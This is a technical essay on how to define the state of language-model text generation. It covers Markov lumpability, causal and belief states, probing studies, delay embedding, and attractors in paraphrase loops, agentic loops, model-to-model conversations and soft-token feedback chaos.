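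A state made up of only the last K tokens would miss whatever older tokens had left in memory. If α is always 0.99, a token's contribution falls to 0.7 per cent of its original size after 500 steps, and if α is 1 it never fades. In sliding-window attention, tokens more than L(W − 1) steps back can be ignored. There is no such general limit here, so the theorems about the window chain don't apply directly.

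Fixed-size memories make attractors easier to study. A cache grows with every token, but these matrices keep the same dimensions, so one can measure the distance between the memory at step 100 and at step 10,000. Computers store the matrices with finite precision, so the number of possible states is finite. If the arithmetic is repeatable, greedy decoding in a purely recurrent model must therefore still end in a cycle, by the same pigeonhole argument as before.

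Many recent models are hybrids, with a few layers of ordinary attention among many that have a fixed-size memory. Park and colleagues list NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, the Qwen3.8 family and Kimi K3 among them. A hybrid's state includes both the fixed-size memory matrices and the attention layers' key-value cache, so a study that recorded only one would miss part of the state.

### Reasoning without writing tokens

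In ordinary generation, the output of one forward pass reaches the input of the next only as a token. In *latent reasoning*, the program feeds back a vector instead. Oomerjee and colleagues describe methods that use the model's last hidden vector as the next input, repeating this several times before the model writes anything. This passes far more information to the next input than a single token can carry.

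When a model reasons in latent steps, the state includes the vector that the program is about to feed back and the cache entries from all earlier latent steps. A researcher who re-encodes only the visible text leaves out this reasoning and predicts what the model would write without it. If the latent steps are deterministic, the researcher can recover the state by repeating them from the original prompt, but if they involve random draws, the researcher also has to record the draws or the vectors themselves.

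Liu and colleagues prove that feeding vectors back can make a model neither observable nor reconstructible. Their theorem shows that such models exist, but not that every latent-reasoning model is one. The injectivity theorem does not rule this out, because it compares a finite number of token sequences, while the possible input vectors form a continuous range. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly argues that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, because their components can map different vectors to the same result, but that they may be invertible in practice for real language.

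Latent reasoning can also leave the visible text unchanged for many steps while the activations keep changing. If the text is the state, the system then seems to have reached a fixed point, even though those activations will determine the next word.

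## Can a short summary stand in for the full state?

The complete states described so far are hard to work with because full windows almost never recur, and neither windows nor growing caches have a natural measure of distance. A *summary variable*, such as a topic label or a text embedding, avoids both problems. A text embedding is a vector that a separate program computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A long run can return to the topic of cooking many times, and two embeddings always have the same number of entries, so the distance between them can be computed. But every summary discards information, some of which may affect the future.

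### How a summary acquires memory

*Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* uses billiard balls to illustrate the danger of tracking only part of a system. Suppose many balls are rolling on a table and an observer tracks three of them. The second ball hits the seventh, which the observer ignores, and the seventh later hits the third. The observer sees the third ball change course for no visible reason, and only a record of what the second ball did earlier helps to explain it. The three tracked balls therefore don't form a first-order system, even though all the balls together do.

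*Projection operators in statistical mechanics* (2020) describes this need for earlier values as a consequence of using fewer variables. Only recent values matter much if the chosen variables include everything that changes slowly, because the influence of the omitted variables then fades quickly. For a chat that switches between French and English, a topic label would be a poor choice, since it omits the language, which can stay the same for thousands of tokens.

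For Markov chains with finitely many states there is an exact condition, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates from a textbook by Kemeny and Snell. Sort the states into groups. The groups themselves form a Markov chain, whatever the starting point, if and only if all the states in a group have the same chance of moving to each other group. With Q for the transition matrix, the sum

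$$\sum_{s'\in B}Q(s,s')$$

must have the same value for every s in group A, and this must hold for every pair of groups A and B. A chain that meets the condition is *lumpable*.

Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is nice, rainy or snowy. The probability that the next day is nice is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so one can merge the two into "bad weather" and the next day's weather will still depend only on the current day's. Merging nice and snowy days fails, because rain follows a nice day half the time and a snowy day a quarter of the time.

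Grouping blocks by their last token fails in the two-token example from the discussion of single tokens, because blocks 00 and 10 both end in 0 but the chance of moving to a block that ends in 1 is 0.1 from 00 and 0.5 from 10.

In that case the loss of information is limited, because one more token restores the full state. Other summaries need an unlimited past. Suppose a label marks each reply in a chat as polite or rude, but does not show whether a polite reply comes from a calm or a tense mood. The next reply is rude with probability 0.1 in the calm mood and 0.5 in the tense mood, and the mood stays the same as long as the replies are polite. If both moods are equally likely at the first polite reply, the chance that the next one is rude is 0.3. After six polite replies in a row it is only 0.12, because a long polite stretch is evidence of the calm mood. Each further label adds a little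 evidence about the mood, so no fixed number of past labels is enough to predict the next one exactly as well as the whole history would.

Such failures are normal. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, note that a grouped chain generally loses the Markov property, and they cite a proof by Gurvits and Ledoux that the exceptions are "nowhere dense". Roughly, an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can spoil a grouping that works. The way windows are built guarantees that K consecutive last tokens make up a window. A hand-picked topic label has no such guarantee, so it is safer to assume that it creates some memory and to measure how much.

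### The smallest exact summary

Another approach is to keep only the differences between texts that affect what can follow. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) group two histories together if they give the same probabilities for all continuations of any length. They call these groups *causal states*.

One can find the causal states by grouping histories that give the same probabilities for the next token, then splitting any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on. In the two-token language, the first round puts the blocks 10 and 11 together, because a 1 follows either with probability 0.5. The second round separates them, because 00 follows 10 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 but follows 11 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The language therefore has four causal states, although three groups are enough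 to predict the next token.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict as well as the entire past does, and that any other set of states that predicts equally well subdivides them. The present causal state and the next token also determine the next causal state, a property that *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls unifilarity. The causal state is thus the minimal sufficient statistic, unlike the key-value cache. In the two-token language, specifying the causal state takes 1.64 bits on average, whereas a text of a thousand tokens contains about 638 bits of information, nearly all of it irrelevant to what comes next.

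The exact version is much less useful for a trained language model. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that different texts almost certainly produce different last-token activations. These normally give at least slightly different next-token probabilities, so nearly every window is its own causal state, and a useful summary has to be approximate.

An approximate summary must also hold enough information to be updated as new tokens arrive. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, give the example of counting the 1s among the last n bits. For n = 1,000, the count takes about 10 bits to store. But updating it means adding the new bit and subtracting the oldest one, which the count doesn't record. If each bit is a noisy copy of the one n steps earlier, keeping the count accurate takes memory proportional to n.

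Feng and Meng also show that generating a future can take more memory than estimating the probability of an event in it. For the hidden Markov processes they study, the memory needed for such an estimate doesn't depend on how far ahead the event is. But when the summary is used to generate T tokens and is updated with each one, small errors add up. The memory needed to hold the total error fixed then grows with the logarithm of T. A summary good enough to estimate the probability that a conversation will end in an argument may therefore be too coarse to simulate the conversation.

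### Beliefs about a hidden process

A *hidden Markov model* is a process with an unseen state that moves as a Markov chain and produces the visible tokens. An observer who knows the rules but sees only tokens can keep a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state given everything seen so far. If η is the present belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after a token x it becomes

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

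The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, in hidden state i, writes x and moves to state j. The denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one. The belief passes the test for a state because it determines the probabilities of all futures, and the current belief and the next token together determine the next belief.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that endlessly repeats three steps: it writes a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random digit is next. An observer who sees 1 and then 0 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is next. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has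 only a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the term "belief state" more loosely, for any function of the past that is sufficient for predicting all future tokens. Under this definition, the whole text would count as a belief state.

A vector that predicts only the next token can fail to meet even this looser definition. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that training on next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that the vector the model predicts from is a belief state. The model can do without one because attention lets it look up old tokens again. As *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out, a transformer is therefore under no inherent pressure to compress its history. Next-latent prediction adds that pressure by also training a small network to predict the next hidden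 vector from the current one and the next token. If this worked perfectly, one could continue the text from the vector alone, without the cache.

### Do transformers form such summaries?

Shai and colleagues had a reason to expect beliefs even in ordinary transformers. Two histories with the same next-token probabilities may require different predictions later, so a model that discarded the difference would eventually lose accuracy. This follows from a theorem for recurrent networks, which can't reread earlier tokens, but it was a hypothesis for transformers.

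The researchers tested this on small transformers trained on text from known processes with hidden states. The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and the possible beliefs about its current state form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression that predicted the true beliefs from the 64 numbers in the final residual vector reproduced the fractal. It also worked on the 80 per cent of the data not used for the fit, and it failed when they shuffled the beliefs among the texts.

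The second process writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many with the same next-token probabilities. No single layer contained the full pattern, but all the layers together did. The distances between the vectors representing the beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The final-layer activation, the most convenient one to record, would have been the wrong summary in this case.

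*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) extended the test to six ordinary language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with no extra training. Each model read 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", produced by one of 40 hidden processes from four families. Most of the models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. The researchers fitted a linear probe to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. At the best layer, the probes' R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes.

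A probe could recover the beliefs merely because the activations contain the next-token probabilities. For two of the four families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did, so this can't be the whole explanation. The result was mixed for the Arch family. The comparison is impossible for Mess3, since the beliefs and the next-token probabilities can be calculated from each other.

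Balcells and colleagues also replaced the vectors at the last ten positions with those that the regression assigned to a different belief. The models' predictions then moved towards what the new belief implied, while a random belief didn't have this effect, so the part of the activations that the probe identified affects the next prediction. That doesn't make this part the models' state, because the cache still holds all 20,000 letters, and the study leaves open whether the extra information in the belief influences later tokens. The processes were also chosen because the models predict them well, yet Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of a model that uses the last three to five letters.

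In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (May 2026), Yan, Yang and Zhong found a transformer that keeps far more than a compact belief. For each training text, they drew one of the 16,796 balanced strings of ten opening and ten closing brackets and scattered its brackets, in order, among random tokens. If all the strings are equally likely, the number of brackets that have appeared and the number still open are enough to predict the rest. Only 66 combinations of these two numbers are possible.

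The transformer predicted almost optimally, but its vectors depended on the entire bracket sequence. After seven brackets, there are 35 possible sequences but only four possible numbers of open brackets, and the vectors differed from sequence to sequence. The number of open brackets left 58 to 84 per cent of the variance in the vectors unexplained, while the full sequence left about 3 per cent. No fixed window of recent tokens can summarise the history in this language, but the two numbers can, contrary to Yan and colleagues' claim that the language has no compact summary. The transformer did not reduce its history to those two numbers.

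The same researchers found strong compression on data from ordinary Markov chains. The identity of the chain and the current token explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the last layer, and this held for chains of order up to 10. The bracket result is also consistent with the probing studies, because a vector can contain a readable belief along with much other information, and a linear probe finds the belief without measuring the rest. Probing can therefore give researchers a good summary, but it can't prove that the model has discarded everything else.

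Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for beliefs about things like the type of discourse, and describes its findings as preliminary. Yan and colleagues come closer to measuring a belief. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements by one of three invented people and expressed its activation as a weighted mixture of three reference vectors, one for each person. The weight on the correct person rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This weight resembles a belief, but there is no exact answer to compare it with.

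Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, avoid having to name hidden states. They build a table with a row for each history and columns for many continuations, and fill it with the model's logits. If the table has rank d, each entry in a history's row is a weighted sum of the same d numbers. The tables for real models were close to low rank, and the approximation quality followed the same pattern as the tables grew.

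Golowich and colleagues then expressed a prompt as a weighted combination of unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts and generated text using only OLMo-1B's outputs for those prompts. Over about 15 tokens, the total divergence from the model's real predictions was 4.95, compared with 17.56 for predictions from a history of only five tokens. So an approximate summary of real text seems to exist. But its components have no obvious meaning, and even when the average error is low, the error can be large on a rare, important token, such as the buyer's name in a contract.

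### Recovering hidden variables from recent observations

When a summary omits part of the state, its recent values can sometimes supply what is missing. For example, two successive heights of a thrown ball reveal its velocity. *Delay embedding* generalizes this by stacking several successive measurements into a single vector. *Modeling Nonlinear Dynamics from Videos* (2024) states Takens's theorem for systems whose motion stays on a smooth d-dimensional surface. For almost any smooth measurement, 2d + 1 successive values are enough to reconstruct that surface without merging any of its points. A frictionless pendulum has two state variables, so the theorem guarantees that five successive angles are enough, although two usually are.

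In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (2024), Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete trained one-layer transformers and state-space models to predict noisy measurements of partly hidden systems. Both learned usable reconstructions of the hidden parts. The state-space models used fewer parameters and made smaller errors.

The theorem does not guarantee this for text, because it assumes deterministic motion in a few dimensions, while sampling adds a random choice at every step. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) warns that delay embedding is sensitive to noise and works well only for simple, low-dimensional systems. *Narrative as a Dynamical System* (2023) applied the method to *War and Peace* by reducing each paragraph to one number and stacking successive numbers into vectors. The measured dimension levelled off when the paragraphs were in their real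 order and kept rising when they were shuffled. This shows that the order of the paragraphs contains structure, but not that a few such numbers determine the next paragraph.

### Text as a rendering of a situation

A commenter on Kirchner's semiotic physics post objected to calling any text a state. If a model tells a story about a princess and never mentions the colour of her dress, the commenter argued, the story is at most a "rendering of a state", because the situation it describes has details that the text leaves out. The commenter added that the model keeps a set of possible situations open and narrows it as the story goes on, without settling on one complete situation. If someone asks about the dress and the answer is "blue", many shades are still possible.

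The commenter is right about meaning. Two differently worded stories can describe the same situation, and one story can fit many situations, so an analysis of what a text is about needs more than a list of tokens. A belief state is a natural way to express the second point, because it gives a probability to each situation the story could describe.

The text can still be a state in the sense used here, which concerns only prediction. In ordinary generation, the text in the window determines the probability that the dress will turn out blue. Even if the model's activations already make blue more likely, they will do the same in another run from the same text. The objection would apply to prediction if the colour were stored outside the text, for example in a hidden vector or in the latent reasoning steps described earlier.

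The commenter's main doubt concerned a user who calls the dress red after the story has called it blue. A belief about the dress alone could not account for this. But the model predicts text, which can contain mistakes, corrections, lies and characters changing clothes, so the relevant hidden situation also includes the writers and what they might get wrong.

### A check for embeddings

Kirchner's post proposes using a sentence embedding to map texts to points in a space of meanings, and suggests that one could define states and trajectories there if the map is "sufficiently well-behaved". Lumpability makes that condition precise by requiring that texts with the same embedding have the same probabilities for the next embedding. Researchers should test this before interpreting basins in such a space as properties of the model.

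The test is to ask whether past embeddings improve the prediction. Let $e_t$ be the embedding after passage t. Fit one model that predicts $e_{t+1}$ from $e_t$, and another that also receives $e_{t-1},\ldots,e_{t-m}$, and compare them on runs that neither has seen. In terms of conditional entropy, the improvement is

$$H(e_{t+1}\mid e_t)-H(e_{t+1}\mid e_t,e_{t-1},\ldots,e_{t-m}).$$

If stacking past values of the embedding gives an improvement clearly above zero, the embedding is not a state. The last token fails this way in the two-token language, where stacking two values, as in delay embedding, fixes the problem. If the improvement keeps growing as more values are stacked, as it would for the polite and rude labels, looking for the missing variable is better.

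An embedding can pass this test and still omit something important. Suppose each chapter of a story is happy or sad at random, and its last line announces the mood of the next. Labels for earlier moods don't help predict the next mood, but anyone who reads the last line knows it. Geiger and Temmel's condition for a grouping that works from every starting point therefore compares a prediction from past labels with one that also uses the original chain's starting state. For an embedding, this means adding a third predictor that uses the text itself. The researcher should also test all three predictors on the outcome being studied, such as whether the model will start to repeat itself, because an embedding that hardly changes can predict its own next value well without predicting the start of a loop.

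## Do attractors depend on the state chosen?

Under full sampling at a temperature above zero, a run can eventually get from any full window to any other. The set of all full windows is therefore the window chain's only attractor, because a run can leave any smaller set. Yet researchers report attractors when models paraphrase their own text, debate one another or chat with copies of themselves.

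These reports are consistent with the theorem. Exact cycles exist under greedy decoding, where the theorem doesn't apply. Under sampling, a run can stay in a metastable set for longer than the experiment lasts. Many other reported attractors are regions in a space of text embeddings, where one point can represent many texts.

### Trapped or slow to leave

Whether a run can be trapped may itself depend on the state. Suppose a model writes only 0s and 1s. With probability 0.9 it picks whichever token has been more common so far, and at a tie it picks either with equal probability. If it reads the entire text and starts with a 1, the 1s lead by one. Let r be the probability that a lead of one ever shrinks to zero. Either the next token is a 0, or the lead grows to two and must then shrink by one twice, so

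$$r=0.1+0.9\,r^2.$$

The applicable solution is r = 1/9, so the 1s stay ahead forever with probability 8/9, even though the next token always has at least a 0.1 probability of being 0. After a tie the process starts again, and one token eventually takes a permanent lead. The share of 1s then settles at 90 or 10 per cent, so this model has two attractors when its state is the entire text.

If the model counts only the last three tokens and starts from 111, the majority changes after about 63 tokens on average and keeps changing back and forth, so each majority is only a metastable set. With a window of 101 tokens, a change would take so long that no experiment could distinguish this model from the one that counts every token.

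If a run leaves a set with probability ε at each step, the chance that it is still there after n steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and the average stay is 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.001, a run that starts in the set has a 67 per cent chance of staying there for a 400-token answer. In a metastable set, a run moves around inside it much faster than it leaves. A long stay alone doesn't make a set metastable, because a run that drifts slowly through a large region also takes a long time to leave it.

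### Paraphrasing the same text repeatedly

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They used 1,000 English sentences and models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and GPT families. In each round, the model sees only an instruction and the latest text. If we count time in rounds and look at the system only between them, the latest text passes the test for a state.

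After the first few rounds, each new paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. Wang and colleagues measured this with edit distance, which counts the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They scaled this distance to lie between 0 and 1. Their score is one minus the average distance between each text and the one from two rounds earlier.

GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The score alone doesn't prove that there is a two-step cycle, because a text that never changed would score a perfect 1. Comparing every pair of rounds gives better evidence. Texts from even-numbered rounds resemble one another, as do those from odd-numbered rounds, while texts from neighbouring rounds differ more.

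The cycle is approximate. With a score of 0.83, texts two rounds apart still differ by 0.17 on average, so the run alternates between two groups of similar texts. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which suggests that these groups are metastable. However, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, which removed much of the randomness. The cycle weakened when they chose a candidate at random instead.

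An attractor must also pull in nearby trajectories. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this by editing 5 per cent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the runs mostly returned to the same two groups. Swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The cycle also persisted when they switched between four models. If the models are used in a fixed order, the latest text is no longer a complete state, because the next text also depends on which model comes next.

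The length of the cycle depends on which texts the model is given. Wang and colleagues also gave it the previous paraphrase and asked for a text that differed from both, which made the state the last two texts. The runs then settled into three-step cycles. In the original version, the text from two rounds ago is an easy choice because it has the right meaning and differs from the latest text. In the new version, that text is also ruled out, so the one from three rounds ago becomes the easy choice.

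Translating a text back and forth between two languages scored 0.87. The task requires the language to alternate, but not that the text return to nearly the same wording.

### When a cycle looks like a fixed point

Wang and colleagues compared the wording of the texts. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) compares their meaning, using text embeddings and a similarity scale adjusted to match human judgements. An *agentic loop* is a program that repeatedly inserts a model's output into an instruction and gives the result back to the model.

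Tacheny ran two 50-round loops with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at a temperature of 0.8, both starting from the same sentence about the power of music to connect people. In the first loop, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping exactly the same meaning. Consecutive sentences had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original settled at about 0.75. In the second loop, the model had to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea. Consecutive similarity varied mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original was usually below 0.2.

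Tacheny found that rewriting leads to a stable region, whereas Wang and colleagues found a two-step cycle in a very similar task. Both can be right. If a run alternates between two wordings of the same idea, the texts form a cycle, but their embeddings are almost identical and look like a fixed point. (The instructions also differed, and a request for more natural wording may encourage a model to settle on one version.)

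The number of attractors in this experiment depends on a threshold. Tacheny defines a cluster as a stretch of the run in which consecutive sentences stay similar and none is too far from the centre, and calls that centre the attractor. The same rewriting run has five attractors when the maximum distance is 0.1, two when it is 0.2 and one when it is 0.3. At 0.2, the run leaves the first cluster after round 18, so that cluster could at most be metastable.

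The negation loop had no clusters at any setting, but this doesn't rule out an attractor. A loop that alternated forever between "music unites people" and "music divides people" would be an exact cycle, but if the embedding placed the two sentences far apart, it would have no clusters because consecutive sentences would never be similar enough to form one.

The state in both loops is the sentence, which passes the test because each round starts from it and a fixed instruction. The embedding is a measurement of that state, and Tacheny explicitly doesn't claim that the embedding space is the true state space. The analysis follows one run of each loop, both starting from the same sentence, so it can't show whether nearby trajectories approach the same region.

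### The state of a conversation

When two models talk, each has its own context window, which contains its instructions and the conversation so far. The full state between messages consists of both windows and whose turn it is. One model's window isn't enough, because the other model may have instructions that don't appear in it. If everything fits into both windows, the shared transcript and the two sets of instructions determine the state.

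In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. In *self-play*, one copy of a model supported a statement and another copy opposed it. In *mixed-play*, two different models debated each other. Ko and Geiping converted each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic to make debates on different topics comparable.

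In self-play, the models' trajectories started in the same region, then each moved towards a different one. This also happened when Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones, and for selected models, repeated runs ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins".

To measure how separate the basins are, they took the average squared distance between model A's final messages and those of the nearest other model, B. They divided this by $W_A$, the average squared distance of A's final messages from their own centre $\mu_A$. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping interpret every score above 1 as evidence of separation. But the numerator can be split into three parts, which gives

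$$S_A=1+\frac{W_B}{W_A}+\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}.$$

The lowest possible score is 1, and a model with the same centre and spread as its nearest neighbour would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2. Nemotron's score means that the squared distance from its centre to its nearest neighbour's is at most half its spread, so these two basins probably overlap. Gemini Flash's score shows that its final messages are unusually close together or far from those of other models. For the other models, the repeated runs are better evidence than the scores.

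In mixed-play, the final region depends on both participants. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own self-play endpoint (0) towards its partner's (1). Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. The models also moved off the line between the two endpoints.

The embedding of the latest message probably fails the test for a state, because it omits the earlier messages and the assigned roles, which are still in the context windows. In Grok 4.1's debates, for example, messages from the supporting and opposing sides moved close together in embedding space, but their stated positions stayed far apart. Two debates can therefore be near the same point and still continue with arguments for opposite sides.

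### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known report of an attractor in conversation is in Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 models. The system card, a report published with the models, describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between two copies of Claude. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such experiments says that basically all the conversations moved from consciousness and philosophy to expressions of gratitude, and then to something like bliss. Ko and Geiping put the share at more than 90 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

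*Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes a passage from the system card which reports that the pattern appeared outside free conversation too, in automated tests where the model had a specific task or role. About 13 per cent of those interactions reached the pattern within 50 turns. This figure measures how often conversations enter the pattern, but we also need to know how often they leave it to tell an attractor from a metastable set.

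Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in seven models. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!", in each of five runs. A judge model assigned each stretch of 14 messages to one of six phases, and the last two counted as spiritual bliss. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached those two phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in earlier phases.

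Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor results from the dynamics of dialogue and not from a particular model or prompt. Their results show that it isn't specific to one company's models. But the model does matter, because under the same conditions three of the seven models mostly stayed in earlier phases.

The dialogues are also too short to show that the pattern is permanent. If the four models left it once in 1,000 messages on average, there would still be a 55 per cent chance that all 20 of their dialogues would stay in it for the last 30 messages. The phase label is an even coarser summary than an embedding, and the study doesn't test whether earlier labels would improve predictions of the next one.

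Different summaries can also produce different attractors from the same kind of conversation. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports that Anthropic later ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models and recorded the main topic. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Opus 4, at about 35 per cent. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of more than 90 per cent, because that figure described a sequence of phases rather than a main topic, and the instructions also differed. In about half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations, the main topic was the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping also found that Claude Haiku commented on the conversation far more than other models did, so the two studies together are stronger evidence of this tendency than either alone.

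### Is text generation chaotic?

Attractors can be more complicated than points and cycles. In a *chaotic* system, trajectories stay within a limited region without ever repeating, and nearby ones separate exponentially. If two trajectories start a small distance δ(0) apart, then for a while their distance is roughly

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta(0)\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

The rate λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. With λ = 0.1 per step, a small difference becomes ten times as large every 23 steps.

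Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model, using greedy decoding. They perturbed a prompt's embeddings with a random vector of length about 0.00025 to 0.0005, generated an answer, and compared it with answers from other perturbed copies of the prompt. Their main measure was the cosine distance between last-token activations, which depends on the angle between the two vectors. They also compared stretches of several tokens, the shapes of whole trajectories, and sentence embeddings of the text.

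In about 90 per cent of cases, the two runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one run produced a different token and the distance suddenly increased. Exponential curves generally fitted this pattern badly, so Jaca and colleagues don't give a single reliable value for λ. Instead, they recorded how many tokens the two runs produced before they differed.

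Jaca and colleagues also estimated the *correlation dimension* D. If the number of pairs of points closer than a distance ε grows like $\varepsilon^D$, the points have dimension D, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a surface. Chaotic attractors usually have dimensions that aren't whole numbers. Activations from the first layer looked like random vectors, while those from the last layer seemed to lie on a structure with far fewer dimensions than the full space's 1,536. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted this structure. D depended on the choice of distance, so they treat it only as a sign of structure.

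These results show that the model is sensitive to small changes, but they don't establish chaos. By the pigeonhole argument, greedy decoding with a finite window must end in a cycle if the arithmetic is repeatable. A cycle has dimension zero because it contains finitely many points, so the estimated dimension can only describe the path that leads to it.

Meteorologists call the weather chaotic even though computer simulations of it also have finitely many states and must eventually repeat. Those simulations approximate a continuous system, in which differences can be as small as one likes. Text doesn't approximate such a system, since two different texts differ by at least one token. The altered embeddings in the experiment are more like rounding errors than edits to a text, because they generally don't correspond to any text that a user could type.

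The small differences can't keep growing exponentially while the runs choose the same tokens, because each new token enters the first layer with the same embedding in both runs. The difference reaches the new token only through attention to earlier positions, and each such transfer moves it up a layer. It therefore passes through at most 28 layers before it reaches the logits, however long the text is. As long as the activations stay within fixed limits, the total amplification is bounded too.

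The sudden jump comes from choosing a token. If the two highest logits are 0.01 apart, changing that gap by 0.004 doesn't affect the choice, but a change of 0.02 in favour of the lower one makes the runs choose different tokens, and from then on they continue different texts.

Varying the size of the alteration could test whether exponential growth or chance near-ties between tokens determine when the runs separate. If the altered embeddings shift the logits by about the same amount at every step, and the shift is small, the chance of changing a token is proportional to the size of the shift. Making the alteration ten times smaller would then delay the first different token from, say, the 100th to about the 1,000th. If the difference instead grew exponentially with λ = 0.1, the delay would be only 23 tokens. Most of Jaca and colleagues' alterations differ in size by at most a factor of two,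 because much smaller ones are lost in the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic. Using 64-bit numbers would allow a wider comparison.

Another of their experiments shows how older context carries the difference forward. The runs never separated when each token could attend only to itself. They separated almost immediately with very short attention windows, stayed together with intermediate ones, and separated after a delay with long ones. Jaca and colleagues explain that, at intermediate lengths, the altered prompt dropped out of the attention window before it could change a token. Traces of it could still pass from layer to layer for a while, as in other models with sliding-window attention. Once those traces are gone, the two runs have the same state and must continue identically.

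### A loop that can be chaotic

A language model can produce chaos if the program feeds back a vector instead of a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, kept a prompt fixed and placed one vector x after it. The model computed its next-token probabilities, and the program replaced x with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

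$$x_{t+1}=\sum_w p(w\mid x_t)\,e_w.$$

Here $e_w$ is the embedding of token w. The prompt and positions never change and the program uses no randomness, so the current vector is a complete state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this vector has 896 numbers.

At each step, the loop multiplies a small difference by the matrix $\tfrac1T\Sigma J$, where T is the temperature, J describes how strongly the network's final vector responds to a change in its input, and Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities. Σ is large when several very different tokens share the probability, and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. As T approaches zero, the loop approaches greedy decoding with a one-token window after the fixed prompt, which must end in a cycle.

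Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a vector added to the residual stream. In one detailed map of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30 per cent of the settings looked chaotic after a few hundred steps. Jones then followed 192 of these settings for 100,000 steps, and 143 had still not settled into a cycle by the end. In this sample and a similar one from another map, the runs that settled took between 600 and 97,500 steps. A run can therefore have an exponent that looks chaotic over a few hundred steps and still settle into a cycle later.

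Jones also proved that this loop has attractors in the strict sense. At one setting, a cycle of two vectors and a cycle of three both attract nearby starting points, so the starting vector determines which cycle the run enters. This result is stronger than any from the conversation studies, but it doesn't apply to ordinary generation, where the program feeds back a single token and the context grows.

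### What a divergence rate can tell us

A divergence rate measured over a limited time can predict how long two runs will stay close together. Jones ran the soft-token loop twice from the same start and changed only how many other runs the computer processed alongside it, which changes the rounding errors. In the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the two runs' most probable tokens differed in 173 of 192 chaotic cases but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. In the chaotic cases, the vectors separated at about the time predicted from the measured exponents. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, a difference of $10^{-16}$ grows to 0.01 after about 107 steps.

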